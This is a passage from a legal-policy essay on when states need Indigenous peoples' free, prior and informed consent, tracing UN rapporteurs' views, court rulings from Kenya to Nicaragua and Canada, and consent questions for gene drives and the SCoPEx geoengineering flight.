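In 2018, the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples used the academic term "sliding scale approach", citing a 2009 book by the legal scholar Gaetano Pentassuglia. Under this approach, the participation a state owes to a people depends mainly on which rights are at stake and what the activity involves. Suriname had made nearly the same argument in its defence in *Saramaka*.

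To measure impact, the Mechanism looks at the nature, scale, duration and long-term impact of an action, including damage to community land or cultural integrity. Scale is only one of these factors, and a large military exercise that disturbs a hunting ground for a week may do less harm than a small waste dump that poisons a spring for a century. The experts also start from the people's own view of the effects and give those people a major role in establishing whether a project affects them. This sensibly addresses the problem in Suriname, where officials decided for themselves which places mattered.

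The Inter-American Court had told assessors to consider cumulative impact but had not said whether that impact could make consent necessary. The Mechanism lists historical injustice and "the cumulative effects of previous encroachments" among the factors that help decide when a state needs consent. A tenth logging concession on a river may therefore require consent even if the first did not.

The scale depends on how far a project may affect people's rights, and the project's size is only a sign of that. The state must seek consent even for small projects, so the scale is misdescribed when people summarise it, as they often do, as consultation for small projects and consent for large ones. Anaya wrote in 2009 that agreement or consent should be the objective wherever the duty to consult applies, and the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples told states in 2018 to ensure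 that consent is "always the objective of consultations". Officials who take the plan for the road to the river people must therefore seek their agreement, although they may still be able to build without it if the impact is slight.

### Mines and wells inside Indigenous territory

Anaya went furthest in his final report to the UN Human Rights Council, in 2013. He set out a general rule that nobody should extract resources within Indigenous territory without the people's free, prior and informed consent. Territory here includes land that a people holds by custom without title, and areas where it has sacred sites or traditionally gathers resources it depends on. Outside the territory, consent may still be necessary, depending on how the project would affect the people's rights.

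The rule has no size threshold because Anaya considered industrial-scale extraction so invasive that it "invariably" affects some protected right. In effect, he used the kind of activity in place of a study of each project's impact, as Stavenhagen's classification of major projects had done. Such a rule is easier for officials to apply and harder for them to evade, but it will sometimes cover a harmless project. Anaya allowed an exception where somebody can conclusively establish that extraction will not substantially affect the people's rights over their land and resources, but he described this as "perhaps mostly a theoretical possibility".

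The authorities he cited do not go as far as his rule. Under Article 32 of the Declaration, states are to consult in order to obtain consent. *Saramaka* requires consent only for large-scale projects. A decision of the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors one of the 1966 covenants, concerned measures that "substantially compromise or interfere with" culturally significant economic activities. General Recommendation 23 of the racial discrimination committee is broad enough to support his rule, but a state can contest it. The argument from invasiveness supports the rule better than the citations do. It is convincing for an open-pit copper mine, but less so for a small quarry at the edge of a large territory.

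Newman had already complained that Anaya's much milder 2009 report offered hardly any evidence that states follow the duty to consult as customary law, although he thought some existed and called Anaya's interpretation reasonable. He was more critical of activists and scholars who claimed that a broad consent rule was already law. Some of them had said that the World Bank accepted this rule, when the Bank required only free, prior and informed *consultation*. That example is now out of date, since by 2018 the Expert Mechanism could report that the Bank's standard recognised consent. But a lender's conditions for its borrowers are weak evidence of what all states must do. Newman's objection applies more strongly to the general rule of 2013 than to the 2009 report.

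Anaya also considered peoples who refuse to attend consultations because they fear that attending will count as acceptance. In his view, a state that has offered a proper process has met its duty to consult if the people clearly oppose the project and decline to take part. But it must then treat them as having "affirmatively withheld their consent". It also may not make schools, clinics or other basic services conditional on their accepting a mine.

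### Agreement on bad terms

Suppose the river people freely sign a contract for a copper mine. It gives them twenty jobs as guards and drivers but nothing for the loss of their fishery. In the 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Anaya warned that consent is not "a free-standing device of legitimation" and cannot validate a deal that leaves the people worse off. Consent protects the people only when they give it on just terms that safeguard their rights. In 2012 he had said that fair terms should include compensation, measures to reduce harm and a share of the benefits in proportion to the impact.

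This follows from the idea that consent exists to protect other rights, so consent has failed if those rights remain exposed after the signing. But it is uncomfortable to tell a people with a right of self-determination that its agreement doesn't count because outsiders think it is getting too little in return. Somebody has to decide when terms are unjust, and a government that has so often ignored a people's interests is poorly suited to do it.

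Anaya's remedy was to make the negotiations fairer. He found large gaps in money, technical knowledge and political influence almost every time a company or ministry negotiated with an Indigenous people. He suggested independent facilitators, and funds for the people to hire their own advisers. These measures reduce the need to question an agreement afterwards, but they can't remove it. Tauli-Corpuz added that somebody should monitor and periodically evaluate any agreement, and that the state must keep protecting the people's rights after they have consented.

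### Going ahead after a refusal

None of the rapporteurs treated a refusal as final in every case. Article 46 of the Declaration permits limits on the rights it contains if those limits are lawful, non-discriminatory and "strictly necessary" to protect the rights of others or to meet "the just and most compelling requirements of a democratic society". This is the legal basis for a justified override, in which the state goes ahead without consent.

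According to the 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, when a people consents to a project on protective terms, there can be a presumption that the project does not violate the people's rights. If the people refuses, that presumption no longer applies, and the state has to prove either that the project limits no rights or that the limits are valid.

To prove that a limit is valid, the government must first show that the right is one it may restrict. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives freedom from torture as an example of a right that no purpose can override. The government then needs a valid public purpose, and Anaya excluded "mere commercial interests or revenue-raising objectives", especially when most of the gains are private. Finally, it must show that the project is necessary for that purpose and that the harm is proportionate. In weighing the harm,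 it must consider how important the affected rights are to the people's survival and any claim to the minerals that the people makes under its own customs.

For the copper mine, the government will probably point to royalties, which Anaya ruled out as a purpose. It might reply that the royalties would pay for hospitals. The word "mere" leaves some room for this argument, but the government would then have to explain why it could not fund hospitals in any other way. The dam is a harder case because supplying a city whose hospitals regularly lose power is a serious public purpose. The dispute would be about whether another site or source of electricity could meet the need. As worded, article 46 applies to every right in the Declaration, so a government could try to use it against the ban on relocation in article 10, though it would need an extraordinary case.

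A state that overrides a refusal still has to assess the impact, reduce the harm, pay compensation and share the benefits. Anaya wanted an impartial court to review every such decision. He also expected companies to make their own assessment and to stay out if the project would breach international standards, even if they held permits. The UN Global Compact, a corporate responsibility scheme, goes further and advises its members not to proceed once a people has refused. The Expert Mechanism reported this advice and said that a state or company that proceeds anyway moves into "a legal grey area".

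The later experts disagree with Anaya, perhaps without intending to, about projects that threaten a people's survival. In 2013 he treated survival as a factor that weighs heavily in the proportionality test, so in theory a large enough public benefit could outweigh it. Tauli-Corpuz listed survival as a separate requirement. In her account, the reviewing body must be satisfied both that the decision is legal, necessary and proportionate and that it does not affect the people's "physical and cultural survival". If the decision fails either requirement, the project should not proceed without consent. Her version is closer to *Saramaka*, where no public benefit can justify crossing the survival limit, and it is the better reading of that case.

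### Is this a veto?

According to Tauli-Corpuz, Indigenous peoples think that others must respect their decisions on measures that affect them, while governments and businesses call this a veto and reject it from the outset. She, Anaya and the Expert Mechanism thought the argument about a veto distracted from the purpose of consent, which is to end the practice of imposing decisions on Indigenous peoples.

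The question still matters in negotiations, because a company has a strong reason to offer the river people a better route or a larger share if they can stop the project, and much less reason if they can only delay it. Under the experts' rules, their refusal would not bind the state absolutely, but it should usually decide whether a mine on their land goes ahead, because the government would struggle to prove its case for an override.

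Some Indigenous representatives consider this too weak. At a UN forum on business and human rights in November 2025, the Indigenous Peoples Caucus (2025) stated that consent "without the power to withhold consent is not FPIC" (free, prior and informed consent). The UN experts agree that a people may withhold consent, but they differ on whether the state may ever proceed afterwards. The critics have good reason to distrust an exception that the state is the first to apply, since its own revenue may be at stake. Judicial review helps only if the court rules before work begins, and when Anaya called for such review in 2013, he did not say that work must wait for the judgment.

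Some UN officials have also left out the exception. Nada Al-Nashif, the UN Deputy High Commissioner for Human Rights, wanted consent upheld "without exception" in every extractive project, according to the Geneva Centre for Human Rights Advancement and Global Dialogue's *Annual Panel Discussion on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2025). A University of Colorado Boulder brief (2025) on that year's session of the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, an advisory body, called consent a binding and non-negotiable requirement for all development, extractive and investment projects on Indigenous land. This overstates existing law, since the Declaration does not bind states and article 46 permits limits, though such a rule would be clear and defensible as policy.

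Governments worry that a consent rule will let small groups block development that a whole country needs. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples collected little evidence on this point, all of it from Colombia, which held about 156 consultations between 1991 and 2012. Indigenous peoples opposed the project in three out of ten cases, yet the national human rights institution reported favourable outcomes for 95 per cent of projects and activities. These figures came from separate submissions, and the Mechanism did not define a favourable outcome, so some projects may have gone ahead despite opposition. Still, the figures suggest that consultation rarely stopped development. Ignoring people can also be expensive, since a work stoppage at an extractive project can cost more than a million dollars a day, according to some of the Mechanism's sources.

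The scale's vagueness is a more serious problem. A ministry can easily decide that its own project is neither "significant" nor "direct." The Mechanism acknowledged that, without clear national rules, officials reach contradictory conclusions about which projects require consultation and which require consent. In 2009, Anaya had proposed that states solve this by writing procedures for particular categories of activity into law and developing them with Indigenous peoples. But Tauli-Corpuz later reported that governments had often drafted consultation laws without Indigenous participation, and that many peoples had responded by writing their own protocols.

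### The rapporteurs since 2020

By the end of her term, Tauli-Corpuz had stated the rule more firmly than Anaya did in 2009. She held that consent is the objective of every consultation and "an obligation in cases of significant impacts" on Indigenous rights. She based this partly on non-regression, the principle that states should not reduce protection they have already granted.

Rapporteurs can't enforce such a rule, but governments sometimes act on their advice. In March 2016 Tauli-Corpuz visited Brazil, which was planning the São Luiz do Tapajós dam on land of the Munduruku people. She criticised the lack of good-faith consultation and the inadequate impact studies. Brazil's environment ministry then suspended licensing. Her visit may have helped, though the ministry's stated reason was that the dam was incompatible with Indigenous peoples' rights under Brazil's constitution.

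Her successor, Francisco Calí Tzay, a Maya Kaqchikel lawyer from Guatemala, took part in an anniversary meeting of the rapporteurs in New York in April 2026. Debates Indígenas' *25 years since the establishment of the mandate of the Special Rapporteur* (2026) reports that the participants warned against models of extraction that advance without free, prior and informed consent. It does not attribute a separate test for consent to him.

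Albert Barume, who has held the post since December 2024, has concentrated on other subjects, but one passage in his first thematic report could lower the threshold for consent. In paragraph 13 of *Recognition of Indigenous Peoples*, submitted to the UN Human Rights Council, Barume (2025) recalled the UN Human Rights Committee's view that states need consent for measures that "compromise or interfere with" an Indigenous community's culturally significant economic activities. The Committee decision that Anaya cited in 2013 had "substantially" before that phrase. Without that word, even a modest restriction on fishing or herding could require consent. Barume did not discuss the difference, so he may not have intended a change.

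The UN's working group on business and human rights also produced new guidance, and its report was on the programme of the UN Human Rights Council (2026) for 23 June. FSC Indigenous Foundation's *New UN Guidance Strengthens the Implementation of Free, Prior and Informed Consent* says the guidance covers the whole life cycle of a business project, which fits the Expert Mechanism's view that consent must be ongoing.

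Meanwhile, governments' reasons for wanting Indigenous land have changed. *Statement by the UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of Indigenous Peoples* (Barume, 2026), a speech to the Permanent Forum, lists five sources of growing demand: minerals for the energy transition, other energy transition projects, carbon markets, conservation areas and security interests. Anaya's exclusion of commercial gain protects less against these. A government that wants lithium for batteries can claim to be slowing climate change, a more respectable purpose than collecting royalties. It would still have to show that it needs this particular deposit and that the harm to the people is proportionate, so disputes will now depend more on those two tests.

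Barume also reported that many countries were retreating from established standards for immediate political and economic benefit. He said extractive, infrastructure, conservation and climate projects were displacing people and going ahead without proper consultation or consent. He recalled that the UN had created his post 25 years earlier in "a compliance era", when a strong legal argument could produce results. He said governments were now widely failing to carry out even court decisions.

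## What courts did with large projects, 2009 to 2026

Since 2009, courts and human rights commissions have applied the Saramaka rule to a game reserve, oil exploration, a bauxite mine and a canal between two oceans. Most of the governments lost because they had not consulted properly, which the law requires even for small projects. The rulings are therefore less informative about consent than one might expect from the size of the projects.

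### The Endorois and a game reserve in Kenya

The Endorois are a herding people of about 60,000 whose land surrounds Lake Bogoria in Kenya's Rift Valley. In the 1970s the government turned the land into a game reserve and evicted them. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which examines alleged breaches of the African Charter, ruled in their favor in *Centre for Minority Rights Development (Kenya) and Minority Rights Group International* (2009). The Commission adopted the *Saramaka* formula but left out the words "large-scale", requiring consent for any development or investment project with a major impact within Endorois territory. Under this wording, a small mine that poisons a people's only river would need consent.

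A game reserve takes little construction, but the Endorois of Kenya lost their pastures and sacred sites to one. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Kenya had created the reserve without first obtaining their consent or telling them accurately what the process would mean for them. Kenya did not dispute the complainants' claim that the Endorois representatives in the talks were illiterate and struggled to understand the government's documents. This is the only international case discussed here in which the lack of consent, as well as of consultation, clearly counted against the state.

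The Commission can only recommend remedies. It recommended that Kenya return the land, pay compensation and give the Endorois a share of the reserve's royalties and jobs, according to ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups. The African Union approved the decision in January 2010, and Kenya had three months to report on its progress. In 2014 the government set up a task force, but its mandate ran out without the Endorois getting their land back.

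### Oil in Ecuador and bauxite in Suriname

The Kichwa people of Sarayaku, about 1,200 people in the Ecuadorian Amazon, had a stronger case than most for requiring their consent. In 1996 Ecuador signed an oil exploration contract for a 200,000-hectare block, much of it on their land. The community turned down the oil company's offer of money, but its crews came anyway and planted more than a tonne of explosives for seismic surveys.

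In *Sarayaku v. Ecuador* (2012), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights unanimously found violations of the rights to consultation, communal property and cultural identity. The Court did not decide whether exploration on this scale needed consent, and it did not have to, because Ecuador had held no proper consultation. It also ordered only consultation before any new extraction project. *The Duty to Consult in the Inter-American System* (Brunner and Quintana, 2012) credits the judgment with a different advance, the Court's first recognition of a violation of the people's collective rights.

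Three years later Suriname was before the Court again, in a case about the Kaliña and Lokono peoples, who live near its border with French Guiana. The state had created three nature reserves on land they claimed. The reserves cover about 59,800 hectares in total, according to the Court's summary, published by Forest Peoples Programme (2016), an organisation that supports forest peoples' land claims. One reserve restricted the peoples' access to their land. In another, Wane Kreek, companies dug an open-cast bauxite mine that damaged the environment and left less to hunt and fish.

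Suriname granted the mining concession in 1958, long before it accepted the American Convention, but mining began only in 1997. In *Kaliña and Lokono* (2015), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that, despite the old concession, the state should have ensured the peoples' participation before mining began. The violation was again a lack of effective participation through consultation, and the court did not base its ruling on consent. It ordered Suriname to rehabilitate the mined area and set up a development fund.

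### The canal across Nicaragua

The largest of these projects was a planned 286-kilometre canal between the Caribbean and the Pacific, more than three times as long as the Panama Canal. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Caso Pueblos Rama y Kriol, Comunidad Negra Creole Indígena de Bluefields* (2024) describes how it would have affected the Rama, an Indigenous people, and the Kriol, who are of African descent. The canal would have cut their shared territory of nine communities in two, and an artificial lake would have flooded 31,000 hectares of forest. A deep-water port at Bangkukuk Taik would have forced the last speakers of the Rama language, who live there, to move.

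Nicaragua's legislature approved the concession in June 2013. It gave a Hong Kong company, HKND, the right to build and run the canal and nine other projects for 50 years, with an option to renew. According to the communities' lawyers, legislators had first seen the bill less than a week earlier. Nicaragua began to consult the communities only after the government and HKND announced the route in July 2014.

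The Rama and Kriol territorial government drew up guidelines for the consultation and asked for legal and technical advisers throughout, and for the UN human rights office to observe. The plan it then agreed with the state included neither, though a bishop was to observe. In early 2015 officials visited each community for one or two days, showed videos and ran group exercises. The impact study wasn't finished, so they could not have fully informed the communities about the canal's effects. According to the minutes, the communities asked for the study's results and for guarantees against expropriation. They authorised the talks to continue but did not approve the canal.

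HKND's consultants completed the study that June. They put the canal in their highest category, for projects whose harm may be "irreversible or unprecedented". They advised the government to obtain the territory's free, prior and informed consent before making a final decision. Fifteen people attended when the government presented the results in Managua in January 2016.

By then officials had helped to draft a consent agreement. On 10 January 2016 a territorial assembly met in a public building where police controlled the entrance, and authorised the agreement's signature. Rupert Allen Clair Duncan, a member of the territorial government, testified that police had kept him and a colleague out. Others told reporters that officials had pressured them and denied them a lawyer. In May the president of the territorial government signed the agreement, which provided for an indefinite lease of 263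 square kilometres. Nothing in the record showed that people at the 2015 community meetings had discussed this lease.

Nicaragua had a signed document titled as an agreement of free, prior and informed consent. The Court held that it was legally defective, because the way the state had obtained it left no basis for concluding that the territorial government had agreed freely. The state had submitted minutes from March 2016 in which the communities endorsed the agreement, but the judges did not accept that they corrected the earlier faults. A state must prove that its consultation was adequate, and Nicaragua had refused to take part in the proceedings and had not agreed to a visit by the Court.

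The neighbouring Creole community of Bluefields complained because nobody had consulted it at all. The state had not yet given it title to its land when the consultations began. The Court held that a people's right to be consulted does not depend on title.

The judgment also widened the consent rule. In paragraph 240, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights repeated the *Saramaka* formula for large-scale projects and added that consent is due, at least, for actions of fundamental importance to a community's well-being, cultural heritage or traditional way of life. These include projects that would resettle or displace a community or endanger its subsistence. The addition has no size requirement. The Court, whose judgments bind states, supported it with non-binding advice from UN experts, namely the Expert Mechanism's 2018 study and Anaya's 2013 report.

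The canal plainly met this test, but the judges considered only whether Nicaragua had breached its duty to consult, and found that it had. ASIL Insights (2024), a series of legal commentaries, reports that the petitioners had also argued that the canal project violated their right to free, prior and informed consent. Their lawyers wanted the Court to order Nicaragua to set aside the canal laws and the consent agreement. The Court ordered neither, and required only adequate consultation before any new legal measure on a canal that could affect the territories.

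That order probably also requires consent for a new canal on the same scale, because it defines adequate consultation by reference to earlier paragraphs of the judgment, including paragraph 240. But Nicaragua can reply that the order itself mentions only consultation. The judges were clearer when they ordered Nicaragua to improve the communities' access to water, health care, schools and housing, and said explicitly that these measures would need the communities' consent.

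The Inter-American Court of Human Rights also found a violation of the right to a healthy environment, although the main canal works had never begun. The state had granted the concession before anyone had studied whether the canal was environmentally, socially or culturally viable. The duty to prevent serious environmental damage applies before construction starts, whether or not damage follows, so a state can breach it by approving a dangerous project that is never built.

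### Colombia's list

Colombia's Constitutional Court adopted the *Saramaka* rule in 2009, in a case about a copper and gold project called Mandé Norte. It later reduced the rule to a short list, which it restated in judgment SU-123 of 2018. The state needs a people's consent in three situations:

- it wants to relocate them from their land
- the project would store or dump hazardous materials there
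- the project's social, cultural and environmental impact is so great that it threatens their existence.

In all other cases the state must consult with the aim of reaching agreement. If the talks fail, the state may decide alone, but its decision must be reasonable and proportionate, and it must reduce the harm. In 2011 the Court held that if every version of a project would wipe out the people, their protection prevails. This is close to the survival limit in *Saramaka*.

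The first two items correspond to articles 10 and 29 of the UN Declaration. They are easier to apply than a test of size, because a ministry can dispute whether a dam is "large" more easily than whether its reservoir will cover a village. The third item still requires someone to predict the harm, and it sets a higher threshold than "major impact", since a project can do great damage without threatening a people's existence.

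### Canada's spectrum

Canada developed its scale separately, from section 35 of its 1982 constitution, which protects Aboriginal and treaty rights. In *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997), the Supreme Court of Canada said that a government must always consult a people that holds Aboriginal title, a collective right to the land itself, about decisions affecting that land. For a minor matter, this may mean no more than discussing the decision. In most cases it means much more, and some cases may require the people's full consent.

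Few peoples had proved title in court, and a government could log the land while they tried. The Haida challenged British Columbia's decision to renew a company's licence to cut old cedar on their islands off the Pacific coast. In *Haida Nation* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the duty to consult arises before a people has proved its claim. The stronger the claim and the more serious the possible harm, the deeper the consultation must be. But the Court ruled that a people has no veto while its claim is unproven, and that even established rights do not always require consent.

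Under *Saramaka*, the state's duty to a people grows with the project's impact alone, whereas in Canada a people with a weak legal claim may be owed little even if a project would do it great harm. The Canadian test is therefore harder to extend to people whose only claim is that a decision endangers them.

In *Tsilhqot'in Nation* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada declared Aboriginal title for the first time, over about 1,750 square kilometres of British Columbia. Once a group has proved title, anyone who wants to use the land must obtain the group's consent. Without consent, the government must justify the intrusion by showing that it consulted properly, has a compelling public purpose and would cause only proportionate harm. It can never justify an intrusion that would substantially deprive future generations of the benefit of the land. The Court also warned that a project begun without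 consent may have to be cancelled if a group later proves title.

The newest dispute is over how far the UN Declaration strengthens this scale. *Xanharu* (2026), Indigenous Peoples Rights International's digest of recent cases, includes *Kebaowek First Nation v. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories*, about a nuclear waste facility at Chalk River, Ontario. In February 2025 the Federal Court held that the regulator should have taken the Declaration into account, and sent the matter back for further consultation aimed at agreement. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories appealed. Mach reported that in October 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal upheld a regulator's approval of a nuclear waste site in the province and ruled that the Declaration does not automatically override Canadian law that conflicts with it.

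### Who decides that a project is large

In all these systems, the state is the first to decide how serious a project is, and it often wants the project built. Nicaragua's government treated its canal as a major project when promoting it, and a 2012 law declared it a matter of supreme national interest. But the government allowed only a day or two to consult each community in the canal's path.

*Saramaka* requires an independent assessment, but the best evidence of the canal's impact came from consultants hired by the company that held the concession. The Inter-American Commission pointed out that the company had paid for the study and that specialists had called it scientifically weak. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights declined to consider these criticisms because neither the Commission nor the communities' lawyers had developed them. The consultants did give the canal their most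 serious rating, but two years after Nicaragua had granted the concession, which was too late to determine what kind of consultation was due.

A people that disagrees with the state's classification has to go to court, where the judges may already favor the project. In Nicaragua, community leaders challenged the canal law within weeks. Before the case was decided, a Supreme Court judge publicly praised the project and said its critics had no serious legal argument. In December 2013 the court rejected the leaders' challenge along with 31 others, reasoning that the state did not need to consult community authorities because an elected regional council had approved the project. The Inter-American Court held that the judge's remarks had compromised the Supreme Court's impartiality. It also held that a state must consult a people through the people's own institutions, even if the people has representatives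 on a public body.

Colombia's interior ministry certifies whether ethnic communities are present in a project area. When the ministry certified that there were none, companies treated the certificate as permission to skip consultation. The Constitutional Court has ruled that the duty to consult depends on whether the project directly affects a community, regardless of the certificate.

Canada has the clearest answer. Under *Haida Nation*, the government makes a preliminary assessment of the claim and the possible harm, and a court can review it. If officials have misjudged the seriousness of either, judges will probably substitute their own view. The way the government then runs the consultation only has to be reasonable. Review is therefore strictest where the state has the most to gain from understating the claim or the harm, and other courts would do well to copy this approach.

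Even good review may come too late. The Sarayaku waited 16 years from the oil contract to the judgment, and the Rama and Kriol waited 11 years from the canal concession. The Endorois had been off their land for more than 30 years when their case was decided. A state that wrongly classifies a project as minor can usually go ahead unless a court suspends the work. A later judgment may bring compensation, but the project may already have made changes that can't be reversed.

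### Suriname since 2007

Suriname has still not carried out the central orders of the Saramaka judgment. It had three years to grant the collective title but had not done so by November 2011. The judgment also required the state to recognise the Saramaka people as a legal person that can own land and go to court. In November 2015, in the Kaliña and Lokono case, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that Surinamese law still did not recognise any Indigenous people as a legal person. The Court repeated the order and extended it to all the country's Indigenous and tribal peoples.

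Suriname's National Assembly received a bill on the collective rights of Indigenous and tribal peoples in 2021 but had still not passed it in 2025. Suriname therefore had no statute implementing the consent rule 18 years after the Inter-American Court of Human Rights announced it in Saramaka v. Suriname. Nicaragua may be no quicker to comply with the Court's orders. The Court lists a new land title for the Bluefields community among the measures Nicaragua has yet to carry out.

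### Whether a refusal stopped a project

None of these international rulings stopped a project because a people had refused it after proper consultation. The states had not consulted properly, so the judges never had to decide what legal effect a refusal would have. In another recent case that fits this pattern, the Inter-American Court ruled against Colombia in July 2024 for allowing oil, mining, tourism and infrastructure projects on U'wa land without prior consultation, according to ELAW's *U’wa Indigenous People and their members v. Colombia*, a summary by an environmental law network.

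The Taku River Tlingit of British Columbia, Canada, objected to a plan to reopen a mine, mainly because of a 160-kilometre access road through their traditional territory. They had taken part in more than three years of environmental review. In 2004, the same day it decided *Haida Nation*, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the province had consulted them adequately and could approve the project over their objections. The case shows that a government that consults well can win in court, but because the Tlingit's title was unproven, it doesn't show what would happen to a people with established rights.

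Refusals have been more effective outside court. The Sarayaku set up camps along the edges of their territory and kept the seismic crews out, and the oil company suspended work in 2003. Ecuador ended the contract in 2010, two years before the judgment. Physical resistance stopped the work when the law had not, but the dispute brought threats and violence against members of the community.

The canal failed for other reasons. HKND never began the main works, and the communities' lawyers argued that the concession had lapsed automatically in June 2019 because no part of the project had started within six years. Nicaragua's legislature cancelled the concession in May 2024. That November, President Daniel Ortega offered Chinese investors a canal on a different route.

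In 2009, after the Embera, an Indigenous people, had rejected the Mandé Norte mine in a vote of their own, Colombia's Constitutional Court suspended the project until there had been proper studies and consultation. It did not treat the vote as final. Suspension may be the most useful thing a court can do about a large project, because it preserves the people's ability to refuse while the project's effects are studied.

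In a national referendum in August 2023, about 59 per cent of Ecuador's voters chose to leave the oil of Block 43, in Yasuní national park, in the ground. By the end of 2024 the government had closed only a few of the field's more than 200 wells. The Tagaeri and Taromenane live in and around the park and avoid all contact with outsiders, so nobody can consult them. In a judgment published in March 2025, the Inter-American Court required Ecuador to protect them from the effects of oil production even where the science is uncertain, and to carry out the result of the referendum.

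## Consent for gene drives and solar geoengineering

Courts could apply the consent rule to a mine or a canal because judges could see on a map whose land the project would take. The effects of gene drives and solar geoengineering may spread far from where someone uses the technology. People have demanded consent for both, but governments have written it into an international decision only for gene drives, with many reservations.

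### Gene drives and the 2018 decision

An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring, while an engineered gene drive passes to nearly all of them. A small release can therefore spread a trait such as infertility through a whole wild population of mosquitoes over many generations.

The consent standard for such releases comes from *Synthetic biology* (2018), a decision by the states party to the Convention on Biological Diversity, usually cited as decision 14/19. In paragraph 10, the states noted an expert group's conclusion that free, prior and informed consent "might be warranted" for releases that may affect the traditional knowledge, livelihood or land and water use of Indigenous peoples and local communities. The group's reason was that the effects of gene drives are so uncertain. Stavenhagen had made a similar argument about dams, because planners often could not foresee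 how a dam would affect a people.

In paragraph 11 the states called on governments to "only consider introducing" gene drive organisms into the environment under three conditions. The first two are a sound risk assessment for the particular case and, as appropriate, measures to limit the harm. The third requires that the "prior and informed consent", the "free, prior and informed consent" or the "approval and involvement" of "potentially affected indigenous peoples and local communities" be "sought or obtained", so seeking it is enough. This condition applies only "where appropriate" and "where applicable in accordance with national circumstances and legislation".

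This wording gives a government several ways to proceed without consent. It can decide that consent isn't appropriate, or accept "approval and involvement" instead, which sounds weaker. It can also seek consent and go ahead without getting it, or point out that its own legislation requires nothing.

But the decision goes further than *Saramaka* in two respects. It has no size threshold and expressly covers experimental releases, which makes sense for an organism designed to spread. It also covers local communities that are not Indigenous, so the neighbouring minority Newman worried about, which lives off the same river, would have a claim to be asked.

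The decision is weakest when a release affects people in another country. Suppose a neighbouring country releases gene drive mosquitoes fifty kilometres from the river people's valley. The river people are "potentially affected", but the text doesn't say whose national legislation applies, and the government making the release will assume its own does. The states also didn't set up any procedure for asking people in another country.

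Both critics and supporters of gene drives presented the decision as favorable to them. Intellectual Property Watch's *UN Biodiversity Convention Agrees Precautionary Approach Synthetic Biology* (2018) reports that campaigners did not get the moratorium on releases they had wanted, but hailed the consent clause as a landmark. GMWatch, a site critical of genetic engineering, wrote that governments must now seek the approval of affected communities, leaving out the text's qualifiers. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research (2024) called the same text "cautious but supportive" of the technology, though "supportive" is generous for a list of conditions.

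A later Convention on Biological Diversity working paper repeated the 2018 conditions. The Outreach Network reported that by 2024 an expert group was preparing voluntary guidance on risk assessment. This guidance would help governments with the first condition but not with the third.

The best-known field programme at the time of the decision was Target Malaria, led by researchers at Imperial College London. It planned to release genetically engineered mosquitoes in Burkina Faso as a step towards releasing gene drive mosquitoes. GMWatch disputed the programme's account of local consent and said that nobody had consulted the villagers concerned. Even if that was true, the decision did not clearly apply, because it covers only organisms that contain gene drives and the first mosquitoes were not meant to have them. Consent to the first release would also not have shown that the villagers accepted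 a later release of gene drive mosquitoes.

### A test flight from Kiruna

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In the most discussed method, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft or balloons would spread fine particles about 20 kilometres up, creating a haze like the one that follows a large volcanic eruption. The particles would lower temperatures without removing carbon dioxide. They might also change rainfall in distant regions, and if the spraying suddenly stopped, the warming it had masked would return quickly.

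Frank Keutsch and David Keith of Harvard University started the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) to find out how such particles mix and spread. They planned to release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of material, mostly calcium carbonate (the main ingredient of chalk), from a balloon, according to SRM360's *SCoPEx*. In the news article *An Indigenous Group’s Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*, Keutsch compared this to the particles a Boeing 747 emits in less than a minute of flight.

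Keutsch's research team planned a balloon flight for June 2021 from Kiruna, in northern Sweden, to test a new gondola with propellers and a winch. The balloon would not have carried equipment for releasing particles. The team considered the flight fairly standard, citing an estimated 300 or more stratospheric balloon flights in 2019. It chose Sweden because no American operator could offer a suitable launch that summer.

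Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Sami, an Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. Nobody had consulted them, and the Saami Council, which represents them internationally, learned of the flight from two campaigning organisations in February 2021 (Oksanen, 2023, *Dimming the midnight sun?*). Later that month, the council wrote to Harvard's advisory committee for the project, the Swedish government and the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon. Its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* warned of "catastrophic consequences" from the technology and objected that the project had consulted neither the Sami nor Swedish society at large. According to Oksanen, the letter also opposed any research of this kind until there was full global consensus that it was acceptable.

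The Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight that spring. SRM360 attributes the decision to the Swedish government, but the company said in a statement, quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *SEAS Sun-Blocking Test Flight Postponed*, that it had made the decision "in agreement with Harvard". The advisory committee recommended suspending any flights in Sweden until after broad public engagement that included Indigenous people. That engagement never took place, according to Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024).

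In late 2023 the researchers told the committee that they intended to suspend the project, according to the committee's closing statement (*Final Report from the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*, forwarded to a mailing list by Lockley, 2024). Harvard announced the end of the project in March 2024. The Sami objection clearly helped to stop the flight, but the project ended nearly three years later, so it's harder to say how much the objection contributed to that. As with the Sarayaku and the oil company, a refusal had worked without a court enforcing it.

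### The size of the step and the size of the enterprise

Under *Saramaka*, a single balloon flight would barely qualify for consultation. Oksanen thinks the UN Declaration required the project to consult the Sami, but article 32 concerns projects that affect a people's land, and this one would have had little effect on Sami land beyond landing a gondola there, so the case for consulting them depends on the flight's purpose.

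In June 2021 the Council and other Indigenous organisations called on Harvard to end SCoPEx. Their letter, the Saami Council's *Indigenous Peoples call on Harvard to shut down the SCoPEx project* (2021), rejected development of the technology above their lands or "in any ecosystems anywhere". They objected to the enterprise, the whole programme of work that might lead to dimming the sun, while the researchers defended the step, a test flight with no particles. A rule that scales consent to magnitude therefore gives opposite answers depending on whether it measures the tiny step or the vast enterprise.

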